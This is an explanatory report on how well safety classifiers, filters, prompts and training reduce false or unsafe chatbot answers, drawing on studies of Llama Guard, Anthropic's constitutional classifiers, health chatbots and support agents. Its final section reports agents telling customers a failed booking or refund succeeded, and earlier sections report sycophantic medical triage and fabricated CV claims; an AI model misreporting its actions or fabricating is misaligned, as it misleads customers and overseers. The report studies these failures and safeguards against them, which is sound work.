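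A more complex probe might carry over better. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, compared a linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. At a 10% false-positive rate, the linear probe caught 69% of errors in long factual answers and the neural network 70%, but on trivia the linear probe caught only 17% and the neural network 69%. This is weak evidence, because the paper lists the same numbers for AUC and accuracy, which would hardly ever match.

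Apart from GPT-3 and GPT-4, the models in these studies were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, and most of the questions resembled a quiz or an exam. Before using such a detector, a shop would have to label some of its own chatbot's answers, including errors that the chatbot repeats, and use those labels to set the threshold.

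## What do safety classifiers catch, and what do they miss?

Safety classifiers are meant to detect harmful content, not false statements. Developers of general assistants use them to stop their models from helping with crimes or encouraging self-harm. A shop can also add one to its chatbot, because several are free to download.

### From a written policy to a score

Meta's Llama Guard is a family of open safety classifiers. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they built the first one:

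1. They wrote a policy with six categories of harm, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and suicide and self-harm. It explains where the line falls in each category. For example, if someone expresses an intent to self-harm, even a kind reply breaks the policy unless it links to health resources.
2. Meta's specialists used the policy to label 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies. They marked about half of the replies as safe and only 96 as self-harm.
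3. Inan and colleagues trained a small language model on three-quarters of these examples. It reads the policy and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the text violates.
4. The probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word serves as a score. A company can get a score for each category by asking about one at a time.

The company then sets a threshold. If a draft scores 0.02 for violence, 0.10 for self-harm and 0.81 for criminal planning, a threshold of 0.5 would flag it and a threshold of 0.9 would not.

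The classifier checks a text only against the policy it receives. To train it to do this, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the policy in some training examples and changed the label to "safe". A company can therefore add or drop categories without retraining the model. But the classifier is not designed to flag a wrong refund period unless the policy covers such errors.

A classifier also needs harmless examples on sensitive subjects, or it may learn to flag everything on those subjects. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a newer open classifier, pairs harmful examples with harmless ones close to the boundary between the two.

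Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a later version with 14 categories. In Meta's own test of English replies, it caught 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. If 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 English replies were harmful, then at the English rates the classifier would catch 69 of them and wrongly flag 1,089 harmless replies. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because Meta's test concentrates on sensitive subjects and most customers ask about ordinary ones.

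### Anthropic's system and its cost

Anthropic built classifiers for Claude, mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution" that lists permitted content, such as lists of common medications, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples for every category, and software translated and rephrased them to add variety.

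One classifier reads the user's message and another reads Claude's reply. The second updates its score after each word or part of a word and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold, so the user does not have to wait for the whole reply to be checked.

Sharma and colleagues tested the system on artificial attempts to get forbidden information about chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that this increase was not statistically significant.

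Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the check much cheaper. A linear probe, like those that detect invented names, reads Claude's internal activity during every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. The system then combines their raw scores:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

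They compared this system with three others:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses testers found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
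| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also appears to have the best record against attacks, with one weakness found, but that count is too small to show that it is safer than the two systems above it.

Anthropic says refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper gives it as a share of all queries, so some of those refusals may have been correct. At that rate, the system would refuse about 500 queries in a million.

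This low rate partly reflects the narrow subject, since few people ask Claude about weapons. Many more ask about medicines, so a classifier that looked for wrong doses would have to judge far more borderline cases.

OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which conversations need a slower check, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about AI chips. The slower check sometimes runs in the background to avoid delays, so an answer may reach the customer before the check finishes.

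### Harmful answers can be true

A true answer can be dangerous, and a false one can sound perfectly responsible. Suppose the leaflet for a child's medicine gives the dose as 5 ml, and a parent asks a chatbot how much to give. The table shows how the two kinds of filter would probably treat different answers:

| Answer | Is it true? | Safety classifier | Check against a source |
|---|---|---|---|
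| Accurate instructions for making a chemical weapon | Yes | Flags it | Passes it if the source supports it |
| "Give her 10 ml." | No | Passes it, or flags it as medical advice | Flags it if it has the leaflet |
| "Give her 5 ml." | Yes | Passes it, or flags it as medical advice | Passes it if it has the leaflet |
| "You have 60 days to return the boots." | No | Passes it | Flags it if it has the refund policy |

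Nothing in the wording of "Give her 10 ml" suggests harm. Llama Guard 4 has a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, but it covers correct advice as well as wrong advice. The classifier may flag both 5 ml and 10 ml if that category is switched on, and will probably pass both if it is off. A company that wants to give medical information needs to give its filter the leaflet so that the filter can tell which dose is correct.

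A few of Llama Guard 4's categories depend on whether a statement is true. Defamation covers only statements that are verifiably false, and the elections category covers wrong information about how, when or where to vote. Meta warns that judging these categories may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where such falsehoods matter a lot.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier versions of Llama Guard recognised requests for misinformation. They turned claims that fact-checkers had found false into 440 requests for articles, then substituted countries and people from around the world. The first version of Llama Guard flagged 4.2% of the English requests, the second 6.1% and the third 42.6%. The third version flagged only 9.1% of the same requests in Igbo.

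Khan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a new defamation category. Many other falsehoods still fit no category, such as a claim that the number of full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. Some of the substituted claims may be true, so a perfect classifier might not flag every request. But these requests at least contained the false claim, whereas a parent's question about a dose is innocent and the error appears only in the answer.

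### Unsafe health answers in 2026

Several studies from 2026 found that general assistants give unsafe health advice. How often they did so varied with the subject and with what the researchers counted as unsafe.

The broadest test is NOHARM, a set of 100 clinical cases that 29 doctors helped develop. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report that the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 8.9% to 24.5% of cases, with GPT-5.5 doing best and Llama 4 Maverick worst. These figures describe possible harm, not injuries to real patients.

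In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which covers nerve pain caused by diabetes, 28 of 300 answers (9.3%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe. The researchers rated only 6 of the 28 as major. *Large language models for late-life depression* found major safety errors in 5.6% of ChatGPT's answers, 10% of Gemini's and 16.7% of those from Doubao, a Chinese assistant. In a test of five general chatbots, a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic", according to Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*

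A safety classifier would label many of these errors harmless. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, mentions chatbots that recommended giving water to infants, left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage, and suggested that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history. The advice about water is false but uses friendly language, and the miscarriage answer may contain nothing to flag because the error is an omission.

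These error rates describe the answers, so they do not show whether a filter passed an unsafe answer or no filter checked it. A study of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is more informative because a safeguard was active. The system is supposed to show a banner linking to a crisis line when it detects a risk of suicide.

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and tested the service on 16 variations of each. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 patients. It appeared in none of the 160 responses for the other 10.

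The banner was also less reliable in some of the more serious cases. Of the six descriptions in which the patient had thought of a specific method, only one triggered it. For one 27-year-old patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms, and in none when it also included normal medical findings. The risk was the same in both versions, but the added findings seem to have kept the safeguard from detecting it.

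The larger problem was wrong medical advice, which the banner was not designed to catch. The main part of the study collected 960 responses to 60 descriptions of patients. AAFP's editorial *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated it for 65% of non-urgent cases. The emergencies it misjudged included severe asthma and respiratory failure, according to the editorial. ChatGPT Health also recommended less urgent care when friends or family played down the symptoms, which resembles the sycophancy that researchers have found in other chatbots.

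According to Medical Brief, an OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. Because the study used invented patients, it can't measure how often real patients receive bad advice, but the 27-year-old's case shows that a few irrelevant details can stop the banner from appearing.

Telling a model to be careful is not enough either. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models with an instruction to assume nothing about a patient's condition beyond what they had been told. This helped, but on average 47.5% of the replies still contained at least one error.

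### Screening medical questions

A company could also screen questions before the model answers them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four classifiers on 1,100 harmful medical requests, on subjects such as poisoning and deliberate overdose, and 1,000 legitimate clinical questions:

| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate questions blocked |
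|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1,085 (99%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian | 1,063 (97%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma | 1,044 (95%) | 53 (5.3%) |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 506 (46%) | 2 (0.2%) |

(The paper also gives slightly higher percentages for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma than its counts imply.)

The three open classifiers stopped nearly all the harmful requests but also blocked legitimate questions, such as one about relieving breathing difficulties in palliative care. OpenAI's tool rarely blocked legitimate questions but missed more than half of the harmful requests.

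Blocking a request can also remove a good answer. Llama Guard reduced the share of harmful requests that the model Llama-3.1-8B answered unsafely from an already low 1.6% to 0.1%. But it also replaced the model's usually good replies with a block, so the model's score for safe helpfulness, which rewards replies that withhold dangerous details and direct the person to proper help, fell from 96 to 1 out of 100.

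A high score on this test is weak evidence that a classifier will catch wrong doses. The test measured whether classifiers recognised dangerous requests, and a parent's question about a child's medicine should pass the screen because it isn't dangerous.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust. They allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan violent attacks and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves.

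OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in its models. It also promised further safeguards and called for industry-wide policies.

Safety classifiers are designed to recognise several of the alleged harms, such as encouragement of self-harm and help with violence. Dangerous medical advice is harder for them to recognise because it can look like good advice. None of the safeguards OpenAI named in its reply checks whether a medical statement is true.

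## How much does filtering reduce false answers?

A company that installs a filter may also rewrite its chatbot's instructions, improve the search or retrain the model. If false answers then become rarer, any of these changes could be the reason. A chatbot can also make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that changed one thing at a time and counted how many correct answers were lost.

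### Withholding an answer when two attempts disagree

Kalai and colleagues tested a filter on its own in their *Nature* paper. Four models answered each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and the filter withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. Without the filter, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly and 28% incorrectly. The 28% is the difference between its share of right answers and its net score of 43%, which deducts one point for each wrong answer.

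| | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, with filter | Errors removed | Wrong among answers given, no filter | Wrong among answers given, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 68% | 28% | 12–13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 68% | 47% | 23–28% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 68% | 49% | 25–29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 33% | 45% | 37–45% |

The filter also reduced the share of correct answers, by withholding some of them. The drop was 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, and the ranges in the last column allow for any loss between those two figures.

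For three of the models, the filter removed about two-thirds of the errors. But roughly a quarter of the answers GPT-5 and Grok 4 still gave after filtering were false. SimpleQA's questions are hard, so these rates do not predict how often a shop's chatbot would be wrong.

The filter worked much less well for Claude. A wrong answer gets through only if the second attempt repeats it, and it repeated about two-thirds of Claude's errors and one-third of the other models'. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats agreement between a model's own answers as weaker evidence than agreement with a reliable outside record.

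Claude was also more cautious without the filter, leaving about a third of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% or less for the other models. It may already have declined many of the questions on which its guesses would have varied, so that most of the errors left for the filter were ones Claude repeated. If so, a company that chooses a cautious model should expect less benefit from this kind of filter.

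On the same questions, telling GPT-5 that an error would lose it a point raised its net score from 5 to 18, while the filter raised it to somewhere between 22 and 32. The filter also did better than the instruction for Gemini. For Grok it did about as well or better, and for Claude it did no better and possibly worse. The filter needs two answers to every question, so it roughly doubles the cost of generating answers.

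### Choosing how many answers to withhold

Many filters give each answer a score, so the company can decide how many answers to withhold. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two such scores, using small models on multiple-choice questions. One came from having the model check its own answer, and the other was the average probability of the words in the answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the self-check and average word probability each kept the 80% of Qwen-7B's answers with the highest confidence. Of the answers kept, 27.1% were wrong with the self-check and 36.9% with average word probability. This difference of about 10 points is between two filters and doesn't measure the improvement over using no filter.

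The difference was larger under a strict standard that allowed at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. The model could then answer 46% of the questions using the self-check, but fewer than 1% using average word probability.

The self-check did less well on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. When it kept 80% of the answers, 39.5% of those were wrong, compared with 44.4% for average word probability. A simpler score, the sum of the words' log probabilities, did better than both, at 37.5%. The best score for one kind of question may therefore be a poor choice for another. Some scores barely help. In Ravikumar's study of recommendations, withholding the least confident ones removed almost none of the invented items.

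### A filter against an instruction

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used the same 50 items to compare a filter with an instruction to abstain. It tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which are older OpenAI models. The table shows the range across the three.

| | Items with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30–50% |
| Filter alone | 18–24% |
| Instruction alone | 0–6% |
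| Both | 0–4% |

The instruction prevented far more false answers than the filter did, but it made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline 10% of the items they could have answered. The filter caused no such refusals. There were only 50 items, so the difference between 6% and 4% is a single answer.

A further test suggests that a filter is a useful backup when a model follows instructions poorly. The test used questions from TruthfulQA and no source material. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained only 62% of the time. With the filter, all three abstained on 98% to 100% of the questions. The test treated abstaining as the right response to every question, so it could not show whether the filter would also have blocked good answers.

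### Instructions and human review in hiring

A model rewriting a CV, like one answering a support question, has a source and should not go beyond it. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) compared two ways to enforce this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each of ten made-up CVs three times for each of two job adverts, producing 60 CVs under each condition. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a different company's model, then looked for claims that the original CV did not support.

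| | Fabrications per CV | CVs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 6.80 | 97% |
| Strict factual rules in the prompt | 0.92 | 50% |
| Before human review | 6.88 | 97% |
| After human review | 2.82 | 75% |

The rules prohibited adding unsupported facts, upgrading qualifiers or reinterpreting experience in one field as experience in another. They cut the number of fabrications by 86%, but half of the CVs still contained at least one. The CVs produced without the rules contained so many fabrications that the remaining 14% still averaged 0.92 per CV. If these were scattered at random, about 60% of the CVs would contain at least one.

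A company that reports an 86% reduction could therefore still be sending false statements to half of its customers. The gap between the two measures should be smaller for support replies, which are usually shorter than CVs and contain fewer claims.

CVs rewritten with the rules kept over 99% of the claims in the originals, slightly more than those rewritten without the rules, so the rules did not work by removing content. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, still added fabrications to 18 of 20 CVs without any safeguard, with an average of 4.65 each.

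Human review worked less well than the rules on both measures, although the difference in the share of CVs with a fabrication could be chance. The reviewer had a list of every true claim in the original CV and a fixed order for checking them, yet missed many errors:

| Type of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or other identity detail | 6 | 0 | 100% |
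| Skill or qualification on a list of things the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Exaggerated or altered claim | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifier, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claim | 244 | 111 | 55% |

Review removed all of the obvious inventions but left nearly half of the plausible additions. It also introduced a fabrication into one CV that had contained none. Similarly, an employee who approves a chatbot's drafts could notice a product that the shop has never sold but overlook a missing condition, such as "unless you bought them in the sale".

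The reviewer was good at catching only one kind of false claim. Each advert included a requirement the candidate didn't meet, and before review, 47% of the rewritten CVs falsely said the candidate met it. Review cut this to 2%, slightly below the 5% with the prompt rules, probably because the protocol told the reviewer to check the advert's requirements. People may catch more errors when they know which ones to look for.

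Takano was the only reviewer, so the results cannot show how well reviewers do in general. The judge model is another source of uncertainty, since it was right about whether a CV contained any fabrication for 18 of the 20 CVs in a sample. Takano did not test the rules and the review together.

### Training a support agent to stay with the evidence

The most detailed evidence on training comes from a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a support agent on replies written by human staff. They first used a model to check 8,680 factual claims in those replies against the documents and customer records that the agent could use. Only 75% were fully supported, partly because staff could see records that the agent couldn't. An agent trained to imitate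 the staff would therefore have learned to make claims that its sources didn't fully support.

They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and learns from their scores. For each past conversation, Qwen3.6-27B wrote eight replies. A judge scored them, and training made the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. The main part of the score was:

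**score = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)**

Here p measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its reply, and c measures how much of the useful, verified content in the staff member's reply the agent's reply also covers. A reply that covers half of that content scores 0.65 if all of its claims have support and 0.49 if only three-quarters do. Other parts of the score reward looking up the right documents and penalise breaking the company's rules.

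When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded only coverage, the judge flagged 77% of the agent's answers for hallucinations. Rewarding only support lowered that to 25%, but the agent became evasive and met the customer's need less often. The final formula is still a compromise between coverage and support. Before any penalties, a reply that covers everything but has only three-quarters of its claims supported scores 0.75, more than the shorter reply with no unsupported claims.

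They compared the trained agent with several alternatives on 500 real conversations that the bank's old bot had failed to handle. The published rates are shares of each system's text answers. The last column shows those rates multiplied by the share of conversations that received a text answer.

| System | Flagged, share of text answers | Conversations given a text answer | Flagged, share of all conversations |
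|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original prompt | 68.6% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Qwen, optimised prompt | 58.6% | 70.9% | 42% |
| Qwen, trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 60.2% | 8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 8.6% | 88.9% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 71.7% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, checking its own draft | 15.8% | 70.9% | 11% |

A program optimised the prompt by trying 50 sets of instructions and choosing the best. This lowered Qwen's rate by 10 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 60. The gap is so large partly because Qwen started with such a high rate. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 17.5% without special training, so switching to it could have achieved most of the improvement.

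The last column also changes the comparison between the two kinds of training. About the same share of each agent's conversations ended in a flagged answer, but the agent trained by reinforcement answered far more conversations, so a smaller share of its answers was flagged. However, its responses did what the customer needed 71.5% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the agent trained by imitation.

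*Do I Really Know?* (2026) found a similar advantage for training over cautious abstention. One method of abstaining made models more accurate when they answered, but they often answered fewer than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, a test of general knowledge. Models trained to check their own facts gave fewer wrong answers than they had before training, and still answered many more questions than models using the abstention method.

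### What the 8.6% includes

The judge in the referral study flagged both false statements and broken rules, such as telling an invited friend how much the inviter would earn, even if the amount was correct. It found outside information in 0.8% of answers from the agent trained with reinforcement learning, and distortions of the evidence in 8%. In an example of distortion from Stoianov and colleagues, an agent reads that a status will update within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

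GPT-5.5 judged the replies both during training and in the test, so the agent may have learned to write replies that this particular model rates well. Stoianov and colleagues therefore had three other models judge the two trained agents again. All three rated the agent trained by reinforcement as the better one, but their rates for it ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%, so the ranking is more reliable than the 8.6% figure.

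The study also tested changes other than training. The last row of the table shows the result when GPT-5.5 wrote a draft, checked it for unsupported claims and rule violations, and then rewrote it. This works like a filter built into the model, and it lowered the rate by less than two points. A separate filter might do better, because here the same model wrote and checked the draft.

Better retrieval barely reduced false answers. On 207 conversations that required the company's documents, the researchers replaced the trained agent's search results with the correct passages, and its false-answer rate went from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the entire collection of documents lowered its rate from 17.5% to 17.1%. The collection had only 12 files and about 47,000 tokens, so a retailer with thousands of articles has more to gain from better search.

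### The trial with real customers

Stoianov and colleagues then ran a nine-day trial that randomly assigned 19,118 customers to one of five systems. Trained assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each of the trained agents without knowing which system had produced them. They found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the imitating agent's answers and 0.6% of those from the agent trained by reinforcement. Critical errors occurred in 3.1% and 0.9% of their conversations, respectively.

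This is strong evidence that the second kind of training worked better, because it comes from real customers and human assessors. The 0.6% is much lower than the 8.6% because it doesn't count broken rules and includes easier conversations. The judge also flagged some harmless additions that people would let pass.

In a second trial, which lasted eight days, the new agent competed with the bank's old bot in about 35,000 conversations:

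| | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a member of staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers back in contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed interactions with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The small fall in satisfaction could be chance. The old bot followed fixed rules and used prewritten replies, so the fall in errors does not measure a fall in hallucinations. Errors fell mostly because the new bot took fewer actions unrelated to what the customer needed. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, although this too could be chance.

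A separate review of 722 excerpts from the new agent's conversations found critical errors in 0.7%. After the launch, assessors found errors of any severity in 12% of 13,615 consultations. The agent also checks a draft of each reply before sending it, and it has better documents and tools than the old bot. The live results therefore reflect the whole system, and only the earlier comparisons isolate the effect of the training.

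### LinkedIn's fall to under 0.1%

LinkedIn reports a much lower hallucination rate, but from a weaker test. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, the company's engineers replayed 100 past support interactions several times with four versions of their agent:

| Version | Responses with a hallucination | Complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 5.3% | 78.7% |
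| Model decides when to search, first design | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Model decides when to search, second design | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full support agent | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

Letting the model decide when to search made little difference. The engineers attribute the improvement in the last row to constraints on the whole agent, which tell it to build its answer from the retrieved articles rather than from what it learned in training. These constraints are closer to instructions than to an output filter. The full agent's answers were also more complete, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less.

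A hallucination rate under 0.1% is hard to establish with 100 interactions. Even if 1,000 independent answers contained no hallucinations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Repeating the same 100 interactions provides less information than independent answers would, because a question that produces no hallucination once will probably produce none the next time.

Using a model to judge the responses adds more uncertainty. GPT-4.1 was used to label which responses contained hallucinations, and in a separate check on 100 chats, the company's automatic evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to show that one version is much better than another, but not to reliably measure a rate below one in a thousand.

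LinkedIn also tested the new system on real users for two weeks. The share of product and technical questions resolved without a member of staff rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. The engineers did not report a hallucination rate for this trial. A customer who believes a false answer may not ask for a person, so the conversation could count as resolved. The trial changed the prompts, retrieval and evaluation together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

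### DoorDash's two claims of 90%

The best-known claim for a filter in customer support has the least evidence behind it. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, describe a chatbot for the people who deliver orders for DoorDash. It answers from support articles, and a filter checks each reply in two stages:

1. Software compares the reply with passages from the articles. If the meaning is close enough, the reply passes.
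2. If it isn't, a language model checks whether the articles support the reply, whether it fits the conversation and whether it complies with company policy.

When a reply fails the filter, the chatbot can try again or pass the conversation to a staff member. DoorDash first tried using a more sophisticated filter on every reply, but it was too slow and expensive.

Jia and colleagues write that the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They do not give the rates before and after, the number of conversations, the period covered or how they counted errors. A 90% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 2%, or from 1% to 0.1%. They also do not report how many correct replies the filter blocked.

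The source mentions that DoorDash staff read thousands of transcripts to decide which aspects of quality to monitor, but it does not connect that work to the 90% figure. The compliance figure concerns company policy, so it does not show how many false statements the filter caught. A safety classifier's block rate for harmful requests has the same limitation.

The design is also a reason for caution, because a reply can be close in meaning to an article and still contradict it, for example by giving the wrong refund period. If such a reply passes the first stage, the language model never checks it. The filter could remove 90% of hallucinations only if the first stage let very few of these errors through. That is possible if most of the chatbot's errors strayed far from the articles, and Jia and colleagues do describe replies that were unrelated or only partly related to them.

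In January 2026 DoorDash reported another 90% reduction, which came from giving the model better context rather than from a filter. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, explain that their support chatbot received so many raw records about each case that it misread some of them and suggested policies that did not exist. They added a step that condenses the records into a short, structured summary before the model writes its reply, and left the check on its output unchanged.

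They tested the change on simulated conversations. One language model played the customer, using details from real transcripts, and another judged whether the chatbot had hallucinated. They adjusted the judge until it matched human labels closely enough, though they do not publish its accuracy. They then tried dozens of ways to summarise a case, and the results kept improving.

Hallucinations fell by 90% in the simulations, and Warne and colleagues write that the improvement carried over into production, but they give no rates or number of conversations. They built the test scenarios from cases in which the chatbot had failed and used simulations to choose the best summary. This is a sensible way to fix known problems, but it tends to overstate the improvement on ordinary conversations. Rates from live traffic before and after the change would show how much hallucinations fell in production.

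The two figures cannot be combined into a 99% reduction. They describe different versions of the company's chatbot more than a year apart, and neither source shows that the second reduction started from the level the first had reached.

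## When should a flagged answer be withheld, and do warnings help?

Even a good filter flags some correct answers, so if a company withholds flagged answers, some customers will miss a correct reply. The company has to decide whether a flagged answer is risky enough to withhold.

### The same filter on two chatbots

Suppose a filter flags 80% of false answers and 10% of correct ones. The table shows how it would sort 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time and 1,000 from one that is wrong 20% of the time.

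| | 5% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 40 of 50 | 160 of 200 |
| Correct answers flagged | 95 of 950 | 80 of 800 |
| All answers flagged | 135 (13.5%) | 240 (24%) |
| Flagged answers that are false | 30% | 67% |
| Passed answers that are false | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |

The filter is equally good in both columns. But the second chatbot gives it four times as many errors to catch and slightly fewer correct answers to flag by mistake, so more of its flags are right. The same result comes from a short formula:

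**odds that a flagged answer is false = odds before the check × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)**

For this filter, the ratio in brackets is 8. If 5% of answers are false, a flag raises the odds that an answer is false from 1:19 to 8:19, a 30% chance. If 20% are false, it raises them from 1:4 to 8:4, or 67%.

When a company improves its chatbot, a larger share of its filter's flags will therefore be false alarms. If only 1% of answers were false, about one flag in 13 would be right. Staff who review the flags might think the filter had broken, even though fewer false answers would be reaching customers.

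### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the chance that an answer is false, H the harm if a false answer reaches the customer, and C the cost of withholding a correct one. Showing the answer costs p × H on average, and withholding it costs (1 − p) × C. The company should withhold the answer when:

**p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H)**

(The penalties for wrong answers in model tests lead to the same calculation.)

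If a chatbot recommends a film and gets a detail wrong, the customer may waste an evening. Losing a good recommendation might be about as bad, so H equals C and the threshold is 50%. Suppose instead that a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. A false "yes" could lead to serious bleeding, while withholding a correct answer means she has to call the pharmacist. If H is 199 times C, the threshold is 0.5%.

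The next table applies the rule to the chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, with a refund question as a middle case. The weights are illustrative.

| Question | Harm ÷ cost | Withhold above | Flagged answer (30% risk) | Passed answer (1.2% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | 1 | 50% | Show | Show |
| Refund period | 9 | 10% | Withhold | Show |
| Drug interaction | 199 | 0.5% | Withhold | Withhold |

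The filter affects the decision only for the refund question. The film recommendation is worth showing even if the filter flags it. That would change if the chatbot were wrong 20% of the time, because a flagged answer would then have a 67% chance of being false. The answer about the drugs is too risky to show even if the filter passes it, so the pharmacy needs a more reliable check, such as a database of drug interactions or a pharmacist.

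The rule needs a realistic estimate of p. A filter's score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of an error only if the filter is calibrated. A company can check calibration by labelling a sample of answers and measuring what share are false at each score level. The company also has to decide whose harm to count. A wrong refund period mainly costs the customer money, but rulings like the one against Air Canada transfer some of that loss to the company.

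### Agents that report success after failing

Some support agents can change bookings and issue refunds as well as answer questions. If an action fails, the agent may still tell the customer that it worked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success" and measures it in 9,876 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. After each conversation, software checked whether the company's records had changed as they should have.

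The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of them (36%) they claimed success in the final message. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could see whether a fix had worked, the agents claimed success in only 3% of failures.

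Advani tested two ways to find these cases from the conversation alone. One was a small classifier that learned from labelled conversations which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success. The other was an LLM judge, which read the conversation and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The classifier takes about a millisecond per conversation, while the judge took about four seconds.

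The published figures imply these results for the classifier per 1,000 conversations, of which about 70 were false successes:

| Conversations flagged | False successes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 (51%) | 14 |
| 100 | 50 (72%) | 50 |
| 200 | 62 (89%) | 138 |

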